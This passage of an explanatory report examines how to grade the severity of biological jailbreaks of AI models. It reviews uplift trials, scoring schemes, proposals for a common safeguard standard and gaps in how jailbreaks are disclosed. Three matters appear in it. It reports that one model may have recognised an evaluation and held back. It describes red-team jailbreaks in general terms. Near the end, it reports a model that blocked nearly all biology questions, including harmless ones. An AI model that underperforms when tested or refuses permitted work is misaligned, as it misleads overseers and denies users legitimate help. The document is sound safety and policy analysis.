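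The value of a narrow jailbreak also depends on the attacker. A trained biologist who can reliably do nine of the ten steps but has a 5% chance of completing the last has a 5% chance overall. A narrow jailbreak that raises the chance on that step to 90% also raises the overall chance to 90%. The novice would still have almost no chance with the same jailbreak. A severity score for a chain of steps therefore requires a list of the steps and a description of the attacker, and developers keep both secret in biology.

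Anthropic's rule about linked findings helps a little. If a company knows of four narrow jailbreaks, each covering a different difficult step, an assessor can raise the grade because the combination is worse than any one of them. But the assessor has to know about all four, and an attacker may have found two, bought a third, and taken the answer for the fourth step from another company's model.

#### Harm that nobody can patch

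After a jailbreak in cybersecurity, the AI company can block the technique, and the owners of the vulnerable software can fix the flaw. Fixing the flaw may make an exploit useless even if someone obtained it before the company blocked the technique. An answer about biology, however, stays useful after the company blocks the technique, as long as the attacker keeps a copy.

The CJS rules treat slow repair of a jailbreak as a reason to raise its grade. A biological scale would also need to consider how many people used the jailbreak before the company stopped it, and what information they got. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If it discovered a method 60 days after someone first used it, the first month of conversations might already be deleted. That loss matters less if the attacker needs continuing advice, because the repair cuts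 off the rest of the project, but the repair wouldn't stop an attacker who needed only a few early answers.

The same difference affects how quickly a company should act. For the most severe cyber jailbreaks, such as one attackers are using to cause a devastating power grid failure, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. In biology, waiting for visible harm would be a mistake, because the attacker would already have finished by the time an outbreak appeared.

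### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale partly on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary for security professionals, welcomes the four axes as a start but warns against repeating the industry's mistakes with CVSS. For years, organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first. The scores measure how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. The commentary cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced its score-based repair rules with a decision process that considers these factors.

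The security industry also developed EPSS, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It can do this because attackers exploit software constantly and leave records. Biology has no comparable record, so a biological severity scale would have to rely on expert judgement about events that have never happened. A score of 3 out of 4 for capability gain could look as precise as a CVSS rating while being based on far less evidence.

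Resilient Cyber's other main objection is that the four axes leave out where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is much more serious in a system with direct control over a company's infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot. Similarly, a biological jailbreak would be more serious in a model that can order materials or operate laboratory equipment than in one that can only write text.

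CNAS covers part of this gap in its own proposal, which has four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the content is compared with what people can already get, and "diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. "Depth", which has no direct equivalent on the CJS scale, is whether a jailbreak works for one message, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out by itself. This axis suits biology because a novice who needs help with a failed experiment has to describe what went wrong and ask follow-up questions. A method that works for only one message would be less useful to that person, even if it worked on every subject.

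*JEF Framework Expansion*, from the AI security vendor 0DIN, describes a scale from 0 to 10 with tests on seven subjects, including a bacterial weapon, misuse of gene editing, illegal drugs and the copying of a Harry Potter novel. Each test measures how much forbidden content the model produces, and the final score also reflects how easily the technique transfers to other targets. The scale gives credit for universality across subjects, but it has too few biological tests to show whether a method works throughout biology. Measuring the amount of forbidden content also doesn't show whether the user could have found it elsewhere, and the first CJS axis depends on that.

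There is also disagreement about who should maintain the scale. Resilient Cyber argues that companies will struggle to persuade others to trust a score they control for their own products, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation with its own AI scoring project. A founding member of that project wrote the commentary, but the concern is reasonable, especially since Amazon reported the bypass that led to the suspension and is now helping Anthropic write the rules for grading future ones. CNAS would have US government bodies reproduce a reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. In June, Anthropic ran that comparison itself and published the results after the government had acted.

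## Trials of how much uplift a jailbroken model gives

Capability gain comes first on Anthropic's cyber scale, but a list of questions that a model answered is not enough to measure it. In biology, researchers usually measure it with trials that compare people who use a model with people who don't. Only one published trial appears to have given novices a working jailbreak. The others used models with few or no safeguards, so their results roughly estimate the most a jailbreak could have added. Most of those trials tested models from 2025 or earlier.

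### A working jailbreak in the hands of novices

Anthropic describes this trial in an appendix to its ASL-3 report. Anthropic recruited 24 people who had studied science or engineering but had no experience in biology, and asked them to spend up to 16 hours writing a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Nobody did any laboratory work. Staff with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans against a rubric written in advance.

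| Group (eight people each) | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Internet search | Similar to the jailbreak group |
| Helpful-only | A model with no safeguards | Significantly better than both other groups |
| Jailbreak | A guarded model and a tool that applied the jailbreak | No significant difference from the control group |

An expert red teamer had developed the jailbreak, and the tool applied it automatically, so participants needed no skill at attacking models. Their position was similar to that of someone who copies a jailbreak from a public forum, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic confirmed that participants could use the tool to get answers about virology, so the jailbreak did get past the safeguards, but the answers didn't measurably improve the plans.

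Anthropic concludes that this jailbreak degraded the model significantly, and warns against assuming the same of other jailbreaks. The evidence for degradation is fairly good, since people with the unguarded model did significantly better than people with the jailbroken one. There is much weaker evidence that the jailbreak gave no help. With eight people in each group, a difference would have to be about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large, for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the text of the appendix gives no scores to show how close the groups were.

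Technical faults also complicate the comparison. The jailbreak group had trouble accessing the model and the tool at first, so Anthropic gave the group three days instead of two. The extra day may have matched or exceeded the time lost.

The trial also lacked a group using the guarded model without a jailbreak. Such a model still explains a good deal of ordinary virology, so without that group nobody can separate the jailbreak's contribution from the help the model would have given anyone. The appendix also omits how many questions the jailbreak worked on, so the jailbreak may not have been universal by any of the definitions that testers use. Zhu and colleagues later found that stronger models lose less accuracy under jailbreaks, so a repeat with a 2026 model might give a different result.

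### Plans written with unguarded models

In other planning trials, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Amazon researchers who compared earlier studies list the uplift from Opus 4 as 2.53 times. Rand had run a similar exercise with the models of summer 2023 and found no significant difference between teams with and without them. Anthropic attributes the change to better models.

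Amazon's own trial was much larger and found no such effect in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports on 527 participants who planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 139 of them in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. They each played a lone attacker with a small budget, and some had help from an unnamed pre-release model.

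The trial tested whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. For the first question, the researchers compared 49 biology participants who had the model from the start with 90 who had only a search engine. For the second, 45 of those 90 returned for another day and revised their plans with the model. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model then graded each one.

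Gupta and colleagues set their standard for "material uplift" before they saw the results. The improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure of a plan's quality, which is ten percentage points for a probability scored from 0 to 100%. It also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological plans met the standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields.

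Experts judged that 19% of the model-assisted biology cases contained instruction as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, but the plans still didn't improve enough to count as uplift. A contest that graded only the model's answers would not have shown that the plans fell short.

A model that greatly helped people starting from nothing but did little for people who already had a plan would not meet the standard for material uplift. This is strict for a test of jailbreaks, because a real attacker needs only one kind of help. The researchers also corrected for the large number of measures they tested, which guards against false positives but makes real effects harder to detect.

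It isn't clear why Anthropic and Amazon got such different results. They used different models, tasks and graders, and an outsider can't tell how capable Amazon's unnamed model was.

A planning study can also fail if its task is so hard that hardly anyone scores, because it then can't show whether one model helps more than another. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial of Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. The comparison group used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, instead of the internet alone, and most people in both groups scored zero.

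### Digital tasks, and what participants wrote about safeguards

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based ("in silico") problems with checkable answers instead of open-ended plans. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and film answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer design and coding tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. Most did one task, either with models or without. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through data collection, Claude Opus 4.

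Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two conditions. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with models as without. On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Virologists had averaged about 22% without models.

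The exception was a long task about constructing a virus, on which people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably left the models with little to add. This suggests that part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source, and that a person who already had it would gain less from a jailbreak.

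Novices working with models also scored lower on a test of molecular biology methods (25.3%) than the models did alone (49.2%). A test that grades a jailbroken model's answers directly may therefore overstate how much a beginner would gain from them.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards. This means only that an automated analysis found no sign of such difficulty in what those participants wrote about their work. Participants were asked what had been unhelpful or frustrating, but the questions did not mention safeguards or refusals. The same analysis found signs of a model's refusal among 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of participants without them, so it was probably not very precise.

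The researchers' data support the claim that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom obstructed questions of this kind, but not their broader conclusion that safeguards hardly mitigated dangerous use. Most of the questions came from tests that a developer might reasonably let a model answer, and SecureBio had left clearly hazardous material out of its virology test. On the long virus task, which was closer to what developers try to block, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts when the researchers ran the models alone. Participants could switch to another model, and only 11% used Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections.

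Whatever the exact figure, many of these novices got substantial help without a jailbreak, so estimates of what a jailbreak adds should include that help in the baseline.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether such help carries over to physical work. In summer 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers were off. The models may have kept their refusal training, but the tasks were ordinary laboratory exercises that were unlikely to trigger refusals.

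The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, so models made no detectable difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and saw far fewer successes than they expected. Given the completion rate in the group without models, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting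 a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They read this as modest uplift and consider anything above 2.6 times unlikely. The estimate is an average per task, and if models raised the chance of success by 1.4 times on each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would rise about 2.7 times. The trial showed no sign of such an effect, but only nine of the 153 participants finished, so it could hardly have ruled one out.

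Models helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Across all stages, people with models were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. They had the most trouble assembling DNA, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text can.

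Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 over the sessions a typical participant attended. Anthropic's threat model assumes an attacker needs dozens of answers. The participants paid nothing per question and risked no ban, so they probably asked more than they needed to, but their behaviour suggests that novices in a laboratory rely on a model continually. If so, they would need a jailbreak that keeps working.

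The other detail points the opposite way, since participants who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells. The first few answers may provide most of the benefit, in which case a narrow jailbreak could be nearly as useful as a universal one. But participants who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide the benefit of asking.

The danger could be greater than the trial suggests, because participants had no help outside their sessions and only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. However, the organisers made the project easier than a real one by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks.

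### From mid-2025 models to current ones

The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares these two studies and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Both studies used models of about the same generation, so better models don't explain the gap. On-screen questions have fixed answers that a novice can copy, whereas laboratory work requires the novice to carry out the answer by hand and notice when something has gone wrong.

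No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. GPT-6 Astra has scored 57.8% on the virology test used in the Zhang study, where assisted novices scored 27.7%, but better test scores won't necessarily help someone whose difficulty is sterile technique. They would matter more in assembling DNA, where the models made many of the mistakes. The same review cites research in which current models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus. Without a comparison group, such a result shows that a model can give correct guidance, but not how far the user would have got with a search engine.

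Company trials with newer models don't show a steady rise either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of companies' biological tests, reports that measured uplift dipped for Claude Opus 4.6. This is possibly because the model recognised the trial as a test and held back, since recent system cards describe models that increasingly notice when they are being evaluated. The comparison finds large uplift in access to information and substantial uplift in design work. It describes uplift across the full chain of steps to a weapon as low, uncertain and inconsistent between models. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, had likely crossed the threshold for helping people who have basic training.

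### What should count as serious

These trials can support very different verdicts, depending on the rule used to judge them. The table lists four results as percentages, with ratios and differences calculated from them.

| Outcome | Without models | With models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital tasks overall (Zhang) | About 5% | Just over 17% | About 3.4 | About 12 points |
| Virology test (Zhang) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
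| Growing cells (Hong) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 | 13.5 points |
| Three core laboratory tasks (Hong) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |

If a jailbreak counted as serious when it at least doubled a person's chance of success, the digital results would qualify but the cell result would not. If it had to add at least ten percentage points, all three results would be large enough, though the cell result isn't statistically secure. A model that doubled completion of the core laboratory tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would meet only the first threshold. Ratios exaggerate changes in very small chances, while a fixed number of points can miss a large relative change in a rare event, which is the kind of event that matters when assessing catastrophic risk.

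The burden of proof can change the verdict as much as the size of the threshold can. The main laboratory result is reassuring under a rule like Amazon's, where someone has to show that a model gives uplift. It is not reassuring if the developer has to show that the model does not double a novice's chances, because the result's interval extends to 2.62. A rule that requires statistical significance is also easier to pass with a small trial, since a trial with 20 people will usually find nothing significant. Anthropic instead required evidence of safety when it activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out the danger.

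#### Novices or experts

The largest trials above recruited only novices, so they provide little evidence on whether a jailbreak would help a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from a model because they can phrase a question precisely and recognise a wrong answer. But experts also have less to gain from basic instruction. A jailbreak that helps experts a great deal could therefore look harmless in trials like these.

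The risk also depends on how many novices and experts would attempt an attack, which nobody knows. A small increase in success among many novices may produce more attacks than a large increase among a few experts.

#### The baseline

Trials usually compare the model with the internet, but search engines now answer many questions with AI-written summaries, which both studies had to keep from their control groups. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. The resulting baseline resembles the internet of a few years ago more than what an ordinary person has now. It suits Anthropic's practice of measuring harm against the tools of 2023 better than it suits measuring what a jailbreak adds today.

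A second choice of baseline is the same model with its safeguards working. This isolates the jailbreak's effect and gives the developer the most direct measure of what fixing it would prevent, but none of the trials above used this baseline. A third is a weaker or competing model whose safeguards are easier to get past.

The most demanding baseline is the best open-weight model with its guardrails removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing new open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models, because a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. It notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks only if the attacker can run such an open-weight model. The largest ones need expensive hardware, and a provider that rents out access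 may apply its own filters.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a universal jailbreak gives a novice a 4% chance of completing a dangerous project and a trained biologist a 32% chance. Without it, their chances would be:

| Alternative to the jailbreak | Novice's chance | Jailbreak's effect on the novice | Biologist's chance | Jailbreak's effect on the biologist |
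|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 0.5% | 8 times, 3.5 points | 20% | 1.6 times, 12 points |
| Guarded model, no jailbreak | 1% | 4 times, 3 points | 24% | 1.3 times, 8 points |
| Open-weight model, guardrails removed | 3% | 1.3 times, 1 point | 26% | 1.2 times, 6 points |

Compared with the internet, the jailbreak passes a doubling test only for novices and a ten-point test only for biologists. Compared with the guarded model, it passes only the doubling test, and only for novices. Compared with the open-weight model, it fails both tests for both groups, although it works on exactly the same questions in all three comparisons.

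If 1,000 novices and ten biologists tried, the jailbreak would add about 35 successes among the novices and one among the biologists, compared with the internet alone. If only ten novices and ten biologists tried, most of the added successes would be among the biologists. So anyone who sets a threshold on individual uplift is also implicitly assuming something about who the attackers are.

### Grading by universality alone

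These difficulties are a good reason to grade a jailbreak by how many questions it works on, without human trials. Testers can run a jailbreak against a fixed list of questions in hours. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared about six months later. Anthropic expects to fix most jailbreaks within one to ten days, so the results of such a trial would usually arrive long after the jailbreak had stopped working.

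Human trials are also expensive and imprecise. A laboratory trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is roughly four times as many people in total as Hong and colleagues recruited, and no company could run such a trial for every report from a bounty hunter. Participants in a realistic trial of a biological jailbreak would also learn something hazardous if the jailbreak works, whereas a test against a list needs only a few vetted graders.

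The main objection is that a broad jailbreak may give an attacker nothing useful. In Anthropic's small trial, novices who could get answers about virology whenever they wanted did not write detectably better plans than people with a search engine. Amazon's biology result raises the possibility that an unguarded model gives novices no material uplift. A universal jailbreak of such a model would get the top grade for breadth without making a novice noticeably more dangerous.

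Developers could reasonably reply that universality is a proxy for uplift, and that they don't need to run a new trial for every jailbreak. They could measure the uplift from an unguarded model once, before release, and treat it as the upper limit for any jailbreak of that model. Each new jailbreak would then need only a quick check of how close it comes to the unguarded model. Anthropic's planning trials and rubric scores already provide rough versions of these two measurements.

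This works only if testers know how uplift falls as answers get worse. A jailbreak that keeps 70% of the detail might provide 70% of the uplift, or almost none if the missing 30% includes the step where a beginner gets stuck. Anthropic's trial is some evidence for the second pattern, but with one jailbreak and eight people it was too small to establish it. Testers would also need to update the maximum as users became more skilled, even if the model stayed the same.

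Automated checks of answer quality are less reliable than the argument requires. Mahato (2026) points out in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* that a refusal rate doesn't show what information an answer still contains. Mahato had AI models from three families score biology answers in 7,200 judgements, and none of them met the reliability standards set in advance. The models did better when they judged one criterion at a time. Human specialists could do the checking instead, but that would be slower.

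Defenders of universality can also argue that underrating a jailbreak is worse than overrating one. If a company treats a useless universal jailbreak as serious, it wastes some engineering time and may block legitimate biologists for a while. If it dismisses a useful one because a small trial found no significant effect, the harm could be irreversible. This is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as serious before anyone has measured their uplift. It doesn't justify giving narrow jailbreaks a low grade by default, since none of these trials measured how much a single expert-level answer helps.

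## Proposals for a common standard, and the cost to legitimate biology

Grading jailbreaks by universality is quick, but each developer still chooses its own questions, pass mark and grader. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would change that. The research institute GovAI wants developers to report on their safeguards in a common form. Two researchers who work on jailbreaks want outsiders to be able to report a weakness without the developer alone deciding how serious it is. Tighter safeguards also hinder legitimate users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions on the model, including those from biologists and ordinary users.

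### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from June 2026, starts from the problem that nobody has an agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how they should strengthen as models improve. It recommends that developers:

1. report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with the rate of false positives on harmless prompts;
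2. report robustness in a standard form, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have;
3. judge the safeguards separately for each major way of deploying a model;
4. specify how requirements rise as biological uplift grows within a capability tier;
5. report how they reassess and update safeguards after new findings;
6. introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable;
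7. add other forms of oversight wherever that access relaxes the model's restrictions.

Shared benchmarks would help explain disagreements like the one over GPT-6 Astra, which scored much higher in OpenAI's tests of biological prompts than in SecureBio's. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological refusals that appeared a month after GovAI's report, could serve as a common list. As with FAR.AI's leaderboard, a refusal score means little without the false-positive rate.

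The recommendation on robustness matters most for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI measures the difficulty of a bypass in expert hours, FAR.AI in dollars and Anthropic in vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts, and nobody can convert one into another. The second half of the recommendation covers capability preservation, meaning how well a model performs after a bypass. A developer could now announce that a universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find and leave out that it preserved nearly all the model's accuracy, or announce a large loss of accuracy and leave out that the jailbreak took an afternoon to find. Reporting both figures would prevent this, although a standard form would still need one definition of "universal".

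Earlier efforts did not go this far. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, but it covers tests of dangerous capabilities, not of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum made no claims in its 2025 taxonomy about which combination of biological safeguards works best, because researchers were still studying how to measure their resilience to new attacks.

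### Raising requirements within a tier

Capability tiers are broad, so a model can become much more dangerous without leaving one. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of Fable 5.1 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, gives an example. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's chemical and biological tests but still below the next risk tier, so the company kept the same safeguards. GovAI would want Anthropic to specify beforehand how much extra uplift within the tier requires stronger safeguards.

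A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast the requirement could rise. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, which would raise their chance of completing a dangerous project from 1% to 3%. On average, the model adds 0.2 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success (10% of two points). If a jailbreak of the next model in the same tier would raise that chance from 1% to 9%, the next model adds 0.8 points. To keep the added risk at 0.2 points, the developer would have to cut the chance of finding a jailbreak from 10% to 2.5%, so safeguards that were adequate for the first model would be too weak for the second.

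The recommendation depends on measuring uplift, but even the largest laboratory trial so far was too small to measure it precisely. Developers would probably have to tie the requirements to test scores instead, even though scores rise faster than practical danger has been shown to. That would still be better than requirements that stay fixed until a model crosses into the next tier.

### Safeguard levels

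GovAI points out that most current evaluations test only the safeguards built around the model, and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It proposes a preliminary list of questions for evaluating all these layers, and sketches how evaluators could combine the answers into "safeguard levels". Each level would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. Unlike Anthropic's cyber severity scale, which grades a single jailbreak, these levels would grade a whole system.

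The summary of GovAI's report doesn't mention universal jailbreaks. They would presumably affect the levels through the evidence on robustness, because a universal jailbreak that preserves capability shows that refusal training and classifiers have both failed. How far that should lower the level depends on how the evaluator combines the scores for each layer of safeguards. For example, if refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and access rules each score 3 out of 4, and a universal jailbreak reduces the first two to zero, the level falls from 3 to 1.5 if the evaluator averages the scores, falls to zero if the evaluator uses the lowest, and stays at 3 if the evaluator uses the highest.

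Using the strongest layer makes sense when an attacker has to get through all of them, because an account ban can end a project that the classifiers missed. When an attacker can choose between routes, it makes sense to use the weakest. A thief with a vetted scientist's password doesn't need to beat the classifiers, so good classifiers shouldn't compensate for poor account security. A single average wouldn't distinguish between these two cases.

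The level also depends on the kind of attacker. A public universal jailbreak should sharply lower the level against novices, but it might barely change the level against a skilled team if narrow jailbreaks had already lowered it.

### Who can report a jailbreak

A standard for reporting robustness is limited by what developers know about their own systems' weaknesses, many of which outsiders discover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that most of these outsiders have nowhere safe to report what they find. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI.

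They report that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear content, that route is a bug bounty, which requires the researcher to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit the finding to the company for grading. A researcher who is rejected or won't sign can only look for a personal contact inside the company or publish the method, which would give attackers access to it before the company could respond.

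Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across disciplines and directs people to the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button that leads to labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a form for legal complaints. Both let users complain about a particular answer, but neither has a place to describe a method that works on hundreds of questions.

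SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots of answers that included redacted guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, so it can't show how the company usually responds. But developers say they worry about universal jailbreaks more than any other class of failure, and leaving even one such report unanswered is a serious lapse.

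Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may encourage companies to stay silent, because acknowledging a report creates a record that a plaintiff could later use to show negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this explains the missing reply, which could also have come from a small safety team with too many messages to answer.

Anthropic has a more open channel for cybersecurity. Since the Fable 5 suspension, anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of that model without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since biology is no less dangerous than cybersecurity. Outside pressure is probably part of the reason, but secrecy about prompts and answers is also easier to justify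 in biology, where nobody can patch the harm from a leaked answer.

### Who decides how severe it is

Developers grade the jailbreak reports themselves, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that they have a motive to rate them as less serious, since companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. Standards also differ so much that a finding one company considers most serious might hardly interest another. Anthropic has published the pass marks of past contests, which makes its standards less opaque, at least in retrospect. For its first three biological bounties, OpenAI announced that a winning prompt had to get the model to answer every question, but not how good the answers had to be.

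As an immediate remedy, they propose that each developer publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside specialist to judge whether a jailbreak is high-severity. They name BioTIER as a standard the rubric could draw on. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published totals would include these cases.

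A very detailed biological rubric could reveal to an attacker which steps the developer considers most dangerous. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing the pass mark, the number of questions and the required level of detail while keeping the questions secret. Outsiders would then know, for example, whether an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's answer would count.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask for three other changes:

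- non-disclosure agreements that protect prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected companies;
- reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm;
- regular exchange of jailbreak data between companies, with public figures on how much they exchange.

OpenAI's continuing bounty already meets the year-round condition for biology, but it remains private. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

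In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. It would vet submitters, grade each jailbreak against one rubric with help from specialists, and notify all affected companies and the relevant parts of government at the same time. After an embargo to allow reasonable time for repairs, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund financed by the companies, and release figures on the frequency, severity and repair time of each model's jailbreaks. Their precedent is CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws between companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

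The clearinghouse would be most useful for a universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Today, it may be unclear whether a finder who reports one through a bounty is allowed to tell the other companies, which leaves their models open to the same method. Even with a clearinghouse, companies would fix the problem at different speeds. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, but a company with no classifiers might need months, and an embargo short enough to satisfy the finder could expire before that company fixed its model. The clearinghouse would also be an obvious target for theft because it would hold a collection of working biological jailbreaks.

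### What other developers and the EU require

Existing safety policies mostly define when a model needs safeguards and are much vaguer about how hard those safeguards should be to break. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all 12 provide for safeguards on deployed models, and nine contain capability thresholds.

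Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, then in version 3.0, has a threshold called "CBRN uplift level 1". A model reaches it by giving attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's equivalent threshold uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for a novice's chances, and Anthropic's original threshold used those of 2023. These baselines are similar, so the companies differ more in how they describe the attacker. None of the three definitions specifies how many questions a jailbreak must answer before the safeguards have failed.

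METR notes that xAI's Risk Management Framework relies more heavily than most on quantitative benchmarks. A numerical limit is easier to check than a promise to reduce risk, but it helps against universal jailbreaks only if people attack the model during the test. Both xAI and Google DeepMind set conditions for halting deployment, and Google DeepMind also sets them for halting development. The Minimal Standard from Timm and colleagues specifies more exactly which attacks a model should resist, but it has no official force.

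The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the same division. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk by the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. A separate measure on mitigations calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, but doesn't specify a number of questions or hours. A signatory could therefore adopt OpenAI's strict definition of a universal jailbreak or FAR.AI's looser one.

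### Fable 5 without biology

The strictest way to prevent a universal biological jailbreak is to refuse every biology question. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Fable 5. Its classifiers redirected nearly every biology question to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, according to HLTH (2026). Anthropic calls this a "fallback".

Anthropic's August 2026 post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains the decision to use a broad filter. The company's tests indicated that Fable could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to separate harmful biology from the rest, and waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. It expected the broad filter to frustrate biologists but used it anyway.

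pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a quick backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting, at a launch where Anthropic was promoting the model's value for drug discovery. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests tripped the filters and stopped some sessions mid-task. One observer joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

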